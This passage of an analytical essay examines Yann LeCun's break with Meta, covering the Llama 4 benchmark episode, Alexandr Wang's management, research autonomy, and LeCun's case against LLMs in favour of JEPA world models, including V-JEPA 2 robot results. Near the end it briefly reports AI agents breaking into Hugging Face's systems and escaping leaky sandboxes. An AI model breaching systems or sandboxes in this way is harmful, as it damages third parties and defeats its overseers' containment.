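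The reports from May and June suggest that Zuckerberg was angry about slow progress and a late model. Heikkilä placed LeCun's remark about the anger directly after the one about benchmarks, so a reader will naturally conclude that Zuckerberg was furious about the fudging. Some of his frustration also predated Llama 4. Wilkins, in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Reportedly Absolutely Furious at His Own Failure*, cites Meta employees who told CNBC that Zuckerberg was already "agitated" about his competitors at the start of 2025, and that he had moved resources from FAIR to GenAI. The embarrassment over LMArena may have added to his anger, but it was probably not the main cause.

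### How Meta sidelined the GenAI organization

LeCun said that Zuckerberg "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". This took several months and began with a mild reorganization. On 27 May, Chris Cox told staff in a memo that he was splitting the organization in two. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), Connor Hayes would run AI products, while Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would co-lead a unit called AGI Foundations, which kept the Llama models. Nobody lost a job, and no executive left. Wilkins describes the change as a demotion for Al-Dahle, who now shared leadership of a smaller unit, but he was still in charge of Llama seven weeks after Llama 4's release.

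Zuckerberg made the larger change on 30 June, when he folded GenAI into Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang, and set up a new lab there to develop the next models, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Later that summer, Al-Dahle led no team and Cox no longer oversaw generative AI, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*.

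LeCun was right about the outcome. Zuckerberg took the next generation of models away from the people who had made Llama 4 and gave it to newcomers. "Entire" is too strong if it means that everyone in GenAI lost their work, because many of its staff moved into the new division, but it fits the leaders better.

### What LeCun was in a position to know

LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team, and FAIR was less and less involved with Llama by then, as Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*. Heikkilä wrote that LeCun "admits" the results were fudged, which makes him sound like a participant, but he was describing what another group had done.

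LeCun could still have heard about it from people who were there, since he had shared a manager with Al-Dahle and remained at Meta throughout the reorganization. He may also have spoken to Zuckerberg directly. But in the interview he described no conversation with Zuckerberg about Llama 4, gave no date, and quoted nothing Zuckerberg had said. Almost everything he told Heikkilä about the affair had been in the press by the summer of 2025, so he could have assembled the account without inside knowledge. His account added a named source to the earlier reports of Zuckerberg's frustration, which had relied on anonymous ones.

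None of those reports mentions Zuckerberg blaming LeCun or FAIR for Llama 4. Both men seem to have agreed that the release went badly, but Zuckerberg continued to believe in LLMs and replaced the people in charge of them.

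## Alexandr Wang as LeCun's manager and the claim to research autonomy

Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, who came from outside both Meta and research, in June 2025 to replace the leaders of GenAI. Wang became LeCun's manager that summer. LeCun's most quoted remark, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do", is about that arrangement and is easy to misread without the question that prompted it.

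### The Scale AI deal

Meta and Scale AI announced their agreement on 12 June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, which valued Scale at just over $29 billion, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (O'Brien, 2025). Scale stayed independent. Wang moved to Meta with a small group of Scale employees but kept his seat on Scale's board.

Wang started Scale in 2016 with Lucy Guo, when he was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then dropped out. Scale hired people to label data, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photos for self-driving car developers. Its workers later also helped LLM developers refine their training data and test their models. Wang therefore knew the leading AI laboratories well, but as a supplier. Zuckerberg believed that Wang's contacts and intensity could help rebuild Meta's research organization, according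 to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*.

LeCun was at the VivaTech conference in Paris the day before the announcement. O'Brien reports that LeCun dodged a question about the deal and said his team's plan had "always been to reach human intelligence and go beyond it". FAIR had a new director, Rob Fergus, who had co-founded the laboratory with LeCun and returned from Google in May to replace Joelle Pineau.

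### LeCun's place in Meta Superintelligence Labs

In his memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg made Wang the company's first chief AI officer and called him "the most impressive founder of his generation". Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* that Meta had put someone who was not a computer scientist in charge of all its AI work, and that its scientists might not like it.

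Wang reorganized the division in August. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, described four groups whose leaders would all answer to him. Capital Brief collected most of the names from other outlets' reports:

| Group | Work | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Meta's large language models, including Llama | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus |
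| Products and Applied Research | Building AI into Meta's products | Nat Friedman, with Daniel Gross |
| MSL Infra | Infrastructure for AI research | Aparna Ramani |

SiliconANGLE (2025) noted when news of LeCun's departure broke that he had previously reported to Chris Cox but now reported to Wang. He reported to Wang for six months at most. Cox had overseen FAIR and the Llama developers as separate groups, whereas Wang ran the language-model laboratory himself while managing LeCun, Meta's best-known critic of language models. Wang's dual role probably mattered more to LeCun than his age did.

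Wang also wrote in the August memo that FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL" and that TBD Lab would build many of FAIR's ideas into larger models, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The American Bazaar called this a more active role for a laboratory whose staff had worked with near-academic independence, and noted that relatively little of its work had previously reached the rest of Meta's AI division.

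### A second chief scientist

On 25 July Zuckerberg announced that Shengjia Zhao would be chief scientist of MSL. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and had joined Meta from OpenAI in June. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab", working directly with him and Wang.

People online asked what this meant for LeCun, who was already chief AI scientist. He answered on LinkedIn the same day, in a comment quoted in Business Insider's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role* (2025): "My role and FAIR's mission are unchanged." Zuckerberg and Wang confirmed this on their own accounts. LeCun added that he looked forward to working with Zhao to get new research into Meta's most advanced models faster.

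In the comment, LeCun made a small concession by describing himself as chief scientist for FAIR, although his title had covered the whole company since 2018. Zuckerberg's phrase "our new lab" suggests that Zhao would direct work on new models and had no authority over FAIR. But FAIR was part of the division where Zhao was now chief scientist, so the two titles overlapped.

The Information, citing two people, reported in October that LeCun had privately told colleagues in September that he might quit as FAIR's chief scientist. The article linked his discontent to changes at FAIR, including a new review of papers before publication. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, gave Zhao's appointment as part of the reason. The reports describe him considering giving up his role, not necessarily leaving Meta.

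Zuckerberg may not have intended to slight LeCun. He said publicly that Zhao had been the lab's lead scientist from its first day and that, with recruiting going well, it was time to make this official. But Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta’s AI teams* cites a report by The Information that Meta gave Zhao the title because he had threatened to return to OpenAI and had already signed paperwork there. Under either explanation, Zuckerberg's decision was mainly about Zhao rather than LeCun.

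### The exchange behind the quotation

In the interview, Heikkilä asked LeCun how he felt about having Wang as his manager. LeCun brushed the question off, saying he was used to working with young people because the average age of Facebook's engineers had once been 27, when he was twice that age. Heikkilä pointed out that those engineers had not been telling him what to do.

"Alex isn't telling me what to do either," LeCun replied. He said that you don't tell a researcher what to do, and certainly not a researcher like him.

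LeCun's famous sentence follows a denial. He was stating a general rule about managing researchers, with himself as the clearest case, and claiming that Wang had followed it. He did not describe receiving or refusing an order from Wang, and the exchange does not mention Zuckerberg. Benzinga read it the same way and wrote that Wang had not been actively directing LeCun's work.

LeCun's denial that he took orders from Wang is believable, even though it would have been embarrassing for a Turing Award winner to admit taking them from a 28-year-old. Wang and Zuckerberg had both said in July that LeCun's role had not changed, and The Information's report on the autumn's tensions was about new rules for FAIR as a whole.

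The denial covers only the direction of LeCun's own research. A manager who never assigns a project can still greatly change a researcher's circumstances through budgets, publication rules and decisions about which results to use.

### LeCun's judgement of Wang

LeCun's assessment of Wang in the interview was more mixed than the headlines, which quoted "young" and "inexperienced". He said that Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know", but that he had no experience of research, of how people do it, or of "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher".

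That complaint is specific, and it accurately describes Wang's career. He had run a company for nine years but had not worked as a scientist. His age is a weaker objection, and LeCun had just laughed off the idea that working with younger people bothered him. LeCun made no similar complaint in the interview about Cox, who was a product executive. Semafor concluded that the outburst was fundamentally about the future of AI. That seems right, though LeCun could have disliked both Wang's inexperience and his commitment to LLMs.

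It is harder to judge whether Wang understood what attracts researchers. By June 2026 he had gathered about 100 of them in TBD Lab, but Meta's pay offers make it hard to tell how much of that was his doing. Some soon left, including Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive who went to OpenAI after seven months. The best example of something that repelled researchers is the new review of FAIR's papers. Six people told The Information that members of the laboratory had taken it as a restriction on their freedom. But the article attributes the review to Meta, so it may not have been Wang's idea.

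Russ Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and formerly Meta's vice-president of AI research, spoke more favourably of Wang to the Financial Times in June 2026. "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen", he said, repeating LeCun's compliment almost word for word. Critics inside Meta told the newspaper that Wang's leadership was frenetic and that he oversold modest progress.

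### Replies from Wang and Meta

Meta did not immediately respond when Benzinga asked about LeCun's remarks in January 2026. Wang responded in May, in Core Memory's interview *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). He said he had seen LeCun in India a few weeks after the criticism appeared. This was probably at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which Wang attended. LeCun had also congratulated MSL on Muse Spark, the model it released in April, according to Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026).

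Wang called LeCun "very outspoken" and said that everyone always knows what he is thinking. (Business Insider mistakenly attributes these words to LeCun.) Wang hoped that quarrels among AI leaders would fade. In the remarks the article reports, he did not address the claim that he lacked research experience. LeCun did not respond to the outlet's request for comment, so the friendly account of their dealings comes only from Wang.

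Meta defended Wang more directly a month later, telling the Financial Times that "Alex's record speaks for itself" and citing the research team he had helped build and the launch of Muse Spark. Meta was responding to an article about his whole first year and did not mention LeCun. Its reply is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that Wang could not do the job, but it does not show how well he managed people whose work had nothing to do with Muse Spark.

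### Five parts of research autonomy

"Research autonomy" can mean several things, and LeCun's position differed across them. For 2013, the comparison below relies partly on his own recollections.

| Part | 2013 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | LeCun set the direction of a new laboratory with very ambitious goals | He chose his own work; Meta pushed FAIR towards its products |
| Publishing | Open publication was one of his conditions, by his account | FAIR's papers needed an additional internal review |
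| Speaking publicly | No known restriction | He spoke freely, but believed some colleagues wanted him quieter about LLMs |
| Staff and computing power | Money was "not going to be a problem" | FAIR had lost staff and resources |
| Seeing results used | No known promise | LeCun said product teams had ignored good ideas; Wang promised to use more of them |

The evidence of lost autonomy is strongest for publishing, since it comes from several people and not only LeCun. Publishing is also the only part he says he negotiated. But an additional review could mean a week's delay or the suppression of anything useful to a competitor, and its effect depends on how many papers Meta held back.

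LeCun remained free to choose his research problems while his laboratory was losing that freedom. He could keep studying world models regardless of Wang's memo, because few managers would try to redirect someone so eminent. A junior researcher at FAIR would have found it harder to ignore a memo about feeding research to TBD Lab. LeCun's statement that nobody told him what to do could therefore be true even if everyone around him was under considerable pressure.

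There is little sign that Meta restricted LeCun's public statements. He continued to speak about both language models and Donald Trump, although either subject could embarrass the company. The Decoder noted that LeCun opposed Trump while Zuckerberg was becoming more willing to align with Trump's administration.

The demand to see results used is different because it depends on other people's choices. LeCun had complained that GenAI's engineers passed over FAIR's ideas. The plan in Wang's memo could address this by giving FAIR a regular route into Meta's largest models, but FAIR would then spend more of its time on work those models could use. LeCun's demand for influence on products therefore conflicted with his wish to work independently of them. His own world models were unlikely to benefit anyway, since TBD Lab was building LLMs.

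### The argument from Bell Labs

LeCun has a general argument for leaving industrial researchers free, which he made on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025. It can be set out like this:

1. Long-term research in industry has depended on companies that dominated their markets and could afford to wait, such as AT&T, which paid for Bell Labs.
2. Researchers who don't publish deceive themselves about how good their work is.
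3. Researchers who are forbidden to publish drift towards short-term work, because a product is then the only thing they can show for their efforts.
4. A company that wants breakthroughs must therefore fund research patiently and let its scientists publish.

To conclude from this that researchers should choose their own problems, LeCun must also assume that a good researcher can judge better than a manager which problems are promising. He comes close to saying this when he says Wang has no experience of research, and when he tells Heikkilä that he is "pretty good at guessing what type of technology will work or not".

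LeCun's claim about dominant firms comes partly from his own experience. When he joined Bell Labs, his boss, Larry Jackel, told him that nobody there got famous by saving money. LeCun had conceived his work on neural networks in Toronto, but Bell Labs' money and equipment let him turn it into his check-reading system. Later, in a corporate shake-up, the laboratory lost much of its funding and was divided among subsidiaries, and LeCun went back to university research. His experience supports his view that research needs a rich sponsor, but it also shows how little protection a laboratory has when its sponsor's priorities change.

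Meta could have paid for FAIR and a language-model programme many times over, with revenue of $46.6 billion in a single quarter of 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. But it had fallen behind OpenAI and Google in AI. A dominant company has the money to be patient, but its executives may lose patience when they see competitors pulling ahead in a field they care about.

LeCun's own plans are another reason not to treat this premise as a law. He told Heikkilä that the most fertile ground for fundamental research was now the "neolab", a start-up funded by investors. Such a company has no dominant market position. He may think investors now play the role AT&T once did, but investors can lose patience too.

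### Whether researchers need to publish

The claim about self-deception is convincing for research that is far from any product. A scientist working in private can compare a favourite idea against weak methods, tune it more carefully than its rivals, and stop once the numbers look good. When scientists publish, reviewers ask for the missing comparisons, and other laboratories try to repeat the result.

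When a laboratory sells or releases its models, outsiders can check them without peer review. LMArena's test of the released Maverick, for example, served the same purpose as peer review. Customers also notice when a model is worse than the one they already use. These checks are crude, and companies can game some of them, but they make secrecy less dangerous for a group like TBD Lab than for one studying world models that may not reach a product for years.

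OpenAI is a counterexample to the claim that secrecy pushes researchers towards short-term work. It published little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The method was new, and *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) credits o1 with helping to popularize similar systems at Google, DeepSeek and elsewhere. Zhao, whom Zuckerberg hired as chief scientist, was one of the key researchers behind o1, so his career contradicts part of LeCun's argument.

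TBD Lab is a less clear case. Its staff work in a secure area of Meta's headquarters that requires special badges, and Zuckerberg and Wang both have offices there. Yet according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, Wang was less focused on the short term than some other leaders, giving priority to improving the models while they wanted to release products quickly. But TBD Lab was still competing with other companies to build the same kind of model, and its researchers were not spending a decade on an unproven alternative.

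Companies can also reward scientists in ways other than letting them publish. Publishing builds a reputation that is valuable at a scientist's next job, so one who may not publish will want compensation, and Meta was paying its new recruits enormous sums. LeCun's argument works best for a laboratory that offers academics ordinary industry pay and the freedom to publish. He praised the research model of Safe Superintelligence, one of the start-ups he held up as good examples, though he also joked that its investors had no idea what they were doing. The company had published almost nothing by then.

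### A company's right to direct its research

Meta could answer that it pays for the research and may decide what it is for. The Information describes the company pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors. DeepSeek's use of multi-token prediction shows that the worry about competitors was well founded.

LeCun can accept that Meta had this right. His conditions in 2013 gave him no say over the company's strategy, and he never claimed they did. His argument is about what works. A chief executive can order a laboratory to produce useful results by next year, but its best people will then probably work on small improvements or leave.

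How much this should have worried Zuckerberg depends on what Meta stood to gain from patience. Meta was not interested in some of the uses LeCun had in mind for his research, such as jet engines and heavy industry, and an advertising business has little reason to fund those for ten years. It has a better reason to fund research on systems that understand video and the physical world, given Zuckerberg's hopes for AI glasses that, in Goldman's words, "see what we see". LeCun could argue that leaving him alone to do that part of the research was in Meta's interest.

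## The dispute over large language models and world models

LeCun considers LLMs useful but denies that making them larger and training them on more text can produce human-level intelligence, a narrower objection than the phrase "dead end" suggests. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs help a great many people, especially those who write, do research or program. At VivaTech later that year he called them superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal.

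He has also claimed that LLMs cannot reason and cannot plan, which are stronger claims and easier to test. In a 2024 interview with the Financial Times, *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, he said they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" and cannot plan hierarchically, meaning they cannot split a large goal into smaller ones. In January 2026 he said the reason is that an LLM has no model of the world, so it cannot predict what its actions will lead to. Even if both claims are wrong, his claim about human-level intelligence could still be right. An LLM might reason well and still understand too little about physical objects to do what a person does.

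LeCun made these criticisms openly while he was a Meta executive. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarizes a public conversation from July 2025 in which he explained what he meant by a dead end and said that LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

### Who disagreed with him at Meta

At VivaTech, LeCun explained that by calling Meta's new recruits "LLM-pilled" he meant that they believe scaling LLMs leads to superintelligence. "They took the pill, and now they're hypnotized," he said. He blamed the job market, saying that the laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying something else.

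LeCun has not put Zuckerberg in that group. Heikkilä's article only paraphrases him as saying that Zuckerberg liked the world-model research, but he said much the same on stage at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him saying that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his work and that the problem was the company's direction. Through 2025, he said, Meta focused heavily on catching up on LLMs because it believed that scale alone would produce human-level AI. Two reporters heard him describe Zuckerberg's support on separate occasions, so a misunderstanding is unlikely, but this is still only LeCun's description of what Zuckerberg thought.

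Meta's spending gives some support to the idea that Zuckerberg liked world-model research. FAIR published V-JEPA 2, its largest world-model project, in June 2025, the month Zuckerberg hired Wang. But LeCun also told MIT Technology Review that Meta had closed FAIR's robotics group, which he considered a strategic mistake. That group would have been an obvious user of such a model. Zuckerberg could have liked the research and still thought that LLMs deserved most of the money. Neither interview describes the two men arguing about whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence.

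LeCun's belief that colleagues wanted him to stop calling LLMs a dead end is a guess, since he did not mention anyone asking him to. It is plausible because Meta was offering researchers huge sums to build superintelligence out of LLMs while its chief AI scientist was telling conferences that this could not work.

LeCun answered the imagined critics by saying, "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong", and that his integrity as a scientist would not allow it. That is a good reply to a demand that he praise LLMs, but a weaker one to a request that he say less about them, because companies often ask executives not to criticize their main product and keeping quiet is not lying. LeCun could answer that, after years of saying the opposite, his silence would have looked like agreement. His integrity explains why he kept repeating the claim but has no bearing on whether it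 is true.

### The argument from data

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text an LLM learns from with what a small child sees. A large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each:

$$3 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens} \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

He estimates that a person's eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. At that rate the same quantity of data takes

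$$\frac{10^{14}}{2 \times 10^{6}} = 5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 14{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is nine and a half hours a day over four years, a little less than a young child is awake. In The Next Web's version, a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text. LeCun concludes that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world.

The arithmetic is fine, but bytes measure the size of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes. A physics textbook takes up perhaps a megabyte and contains things no child could discover by looking around. People select and condense what they write down, whereas successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Children born blind also learn to reason normally without any of this visual data.

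LeCun accepts that video is redundant and thinks this helps systems learn. A system that learns by prediction needs data in which one part helps predict another. A perfectly compressed video would look like random noise, with nothing left to predict. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, the frames are redundant because balls still exist when hidden, and a system can learn that fact from the redundancy.

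This is a good reason to train on video, but it no longer relies on comparing quantities. If redundancy is useful, 10^14 bytes of video and 10^14 bytes of text are not equal in any important sense. LeCun's own V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, about 70 times what he calculates a four-year-old has seen, yet a four-year-old is far better at handling objects. Some of the difference is probably because a child also moves, touches things and sees what happens.

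### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun also argues that long answers from an LLM are bound to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This falls quickly as answers get longer:

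| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula is correct, but both of its assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, because a model that has understood a problem will get most of the following tokens right, and many tokens are harmless choices between synonyms. The assumption that the model can't recover does even more of the work. A model can notice a mistake, say so and go back. If it catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the formula becomes

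$$P(\text{correct}) = \bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

With a 1% error rate and 1,000 tokens, repairing 99% of the errors raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.004% to 90%.

Another remedy is to generate several answers and keep the best. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being right and a reliable checker can recognize a correct answer, ten independent attempts will succeed 99% of the time. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun described systems in which an LLM produces many candidates and a second network picks the best. He added that a computer can run and check programs and mathematical proofs. But he said that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs", and that for most questions a human still has to judge the answer.

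World models also accumulate errors. The V-JEPA 2 paper lists this among the model's limitations, since the model bases each prediction on the previous one and becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. To limit these errors, the robot takes one step, observes the result and plans again, much as a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else.

LeCun's complaint in July 2025 that LLMs spend a fixed amount of computation on every response is also outdated. It was a fair description of models that answer immediately, but reasoning models such as o1 spend more computation on harder problems.

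### How JEPA works

LeCun's case for predicting abstract representations begins with a difference between text and video. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. The Next Web gives his example of a camera panning across a room. A model cannot determine what will come into view, so if it has to predict every pixel, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

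He compares his alternative to the laws of gases. A physicist can predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without knowing where any molecule is. JEPA tries to learn which quantities of that kind to keep. In V-JEPA 2, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used this procedure:

1. The training program takes a video clip, *y*, and makes a second version, *x*, with patches missing.
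2. One encoder, a neural network, turns the incomplete clip into a representation, which is a long list of numbers for each remaining patch.
3. A second encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first, does the same for the complete clip.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the representation of the incomplete clip and the positions of the missing patches. It predicts what the second encoder produced for those patches.
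5. The program measures the distance between prediction and target, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training minimizes

$$\left\| P_\phi\bigl(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)\bigr) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\bigr) \right\|_1$$

where *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and Δ the positions of the missing patches. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. At no point does the system have to redraw the missing pixels. If the patch shows leaves moving in the wind, the encoder can represent "tree" and leave out the position of each leaf.

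This freedom allows a failure that researchers call collapse, in which the encoder ignores the video and outputs the same numbers, say all zeros, for every clip. The predictor would then output zeros as well, the distance between the two outputs would be zero, and the system would get a perfect score without having learned anything.

V-JEPA 2 has two protections against it, both in the term on the right. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that the program never adjusts the second encoder to make its output easier to predict. The second encoder instead follows the first at a distance. After each step its weights become

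$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$$

with *m* slightly below 1, so they are a moving average of the first encoder's recent weights. The two networks therefore cannot quickly agree on a constant. These protections work in practice, though a constant output would still score zero if training ever reached it.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes another common method, which adds a penalty to the score when representations of different inputs vary too little or when their components duplicate one another. A constant representation doesn't vary, so the penalty rules it out.

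### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on 22 million samples. Most were YouTube videos, and the rest were instructional clips, clips of people handling objects, and a million still images. The model was good at anticipating what people would do. When shown a video of someone cooking, it included the correct action one second ahead in its five best guesses 39.7% of the time. The best earlier system, which included an LLM with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. The model was less accurate when it predicted further ahead.

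To plan, a model has to predict the effects of its own actions as well as how a video will continue. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including failed attempts. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". It predicts the representation of the next frame from the current scene and a proposed movement.

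A researcher gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the photograph. It then samples again near the best movements, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the chosen movement and takes a new picture, and the search starts over.

The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy human demonstrations, and gave each model ten attempts per task in each laboratory. These are the averages:

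| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video, was also used for planning in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a model can plan without generating a complete picture of the future.

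But the researchers gave the robot a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two extra photographs of intermediate stages, so they had done the hierarchical part of the planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. They did not compare their system with a robot controller built on a large language model, such as those Google has made from Gemini since 2025, so the experiment does not settle LeCun's dispute with his colleagues.

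Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and the combined system achieved record results on several benchmarks among models with 8 billion parameters. They suggested giving robots their goals in language as well. FAIR's own researchers therefore treated LLMs and world models as complementary, and Meta could have pursued both.

### World models in 2026

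Later work has improved on these results. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), a paper from November, started from V-JEPA 2-AC and added a "self-model" that learns which intermediate goals the robot can actually reach. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on 180 demonstrations by human operators and allowed each planning method 360 practice episodes. They then ran six tasks with 20 attempts each:

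- The new method, RS-JEPA, succeeded in 64 of 120 attempts, and V-JEPA 2-AC in 24.
- When a cup blocked a drawer, V-JEPA 2-AC stalled and succeeded 3 times in 20. RS-JEPA moved the cup first and succeeded 12 times.
- When a cube was inside a closed drawer, RS-JEPA opened the drawer first and succeeded 9 times.
- Before its practice on the robot, RS-JEPA succeeded only 26 times in 120, hardly better than the original.

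Moving the cup to open the drawer is the kind of planning LeCun had in mind, and this time nobody gave the robot photographs of the intermediate steps. But the robot improved through practice, and it still failed almost half the time on tasks it had practised for. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that other companies' robots need enormous amounts of human-operated data for each task and adapt badly when their surroundings change. JEPA has reduced the need for robot data, but some is still required.

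*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) goes further in that direction. It keeps the V-JEPA encoder but replaces the 62 hours of recordings with a large mixture of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, to find out how performance grows with more data and a larger predictor. This is the scaling strategy that made LLMs successful, applied to LeCun's architecture.

LeCun has himself worked on planning over longer periods. *FF-JEPA* (2026) cites three 2026 papers he co-wrote on hierarchical world models. In this approach, a high-level model makes rough predictions over long periods and a lower-level one fills in the details.

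Other researchers have criticized how JEPA handles uncertainty. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that existing versions make a single prediction and cannot represent several possible futures. If a cup on the edge of a table may fall or stay, the predictor has to produce one representation, perhaps something between the two, which is a smaller version of the blurry average LeCun objects to in video generators. The paper proposes predicting a distribution instead, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have tested that only in theory and in toy experiments.

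Generative models have also improved. In September 2026 World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's start-up, announced a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video from a few images while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that performance improves with more training computation. A model of this type avoids the blur because it generates one plausible future instead of an average of all of them. LeCun's claim that predicting pixels doesn't work now needs qualifying, though such a model may still be too slow to choose a robot's next movement.

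Researchers also disagree about what a world model has to contain. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), said that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal representation of physics would produce general intelligence.

### What LLMs did in 2026, and LeCun's replies

LeCun's statement that LLMs cannot reason "in any reasonable definition" looked wrong by the end of 2026. In October, Anthropic reported that an internal version of its Claude model had, without human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It is hard to define reasoning in a way that includes what mathematicians do but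 excludes finding such proofs.

The claim that LLMs cannot plan has also held up poorly for work done on a computer. LLM-based agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which can't be done by choosing each line of code without considering the whole. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which took many steps towards a goal.

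Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about incidents of this kind in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published on 1 October. He said they were "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said. He was talking about safety, but his reply is in tension with his view that LLMs cannot plan, since an agent has to plan how to carry out a complicated request. The interview came out before the mathematical results of October and November.

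His main defence is that the newest systems are not pure LLMs. He told MIT Technology Review that they combine an LLM with perception systems and with code that solves particular problems, so that the LLM acts as a kind of coordinator. That is true of many products, and search and checking help with mathematics. But this defence works only if his claim is limited to pure LLMs, and Meta's recruits were not committed to those. They believed that the development that began with LLMs would lead to superintelligence. Adding search, tools and training on checkable problems is part of that development. If it does lead to superintelligence, they were right in the sense that mattered to Zuckerberg, even if the result is not a pure LLM.

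LeCun's other reply, about the physical world, is stronger. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing and walking, are hard for computers, and vice versa. In July 2026 he pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, and that no machine could match a house cat. Success in mathematics does not refute this. An agent writing software can try something, read the result and undo it, so it needs to predict less. A robot benefits more from predicting what will happen because it cannot undo a mistake such as dropping a glass.

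One experiment that 蒋 describes fits his view. In 2024 researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map. The result shows that a model can predict text well without a usable picture of the place the text describes. This model was trained only on directions, so the experiment can't be used to predict how a large model of 2026 would do.

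The lack of household robots is evidence against every approach tried so far, including LeCun's. He has had some encouraging laboratory results using world models with cups and drawers, but no one has yet shown that these models can do the physical work he says LLMs will never do.

### The promised "baby" versions

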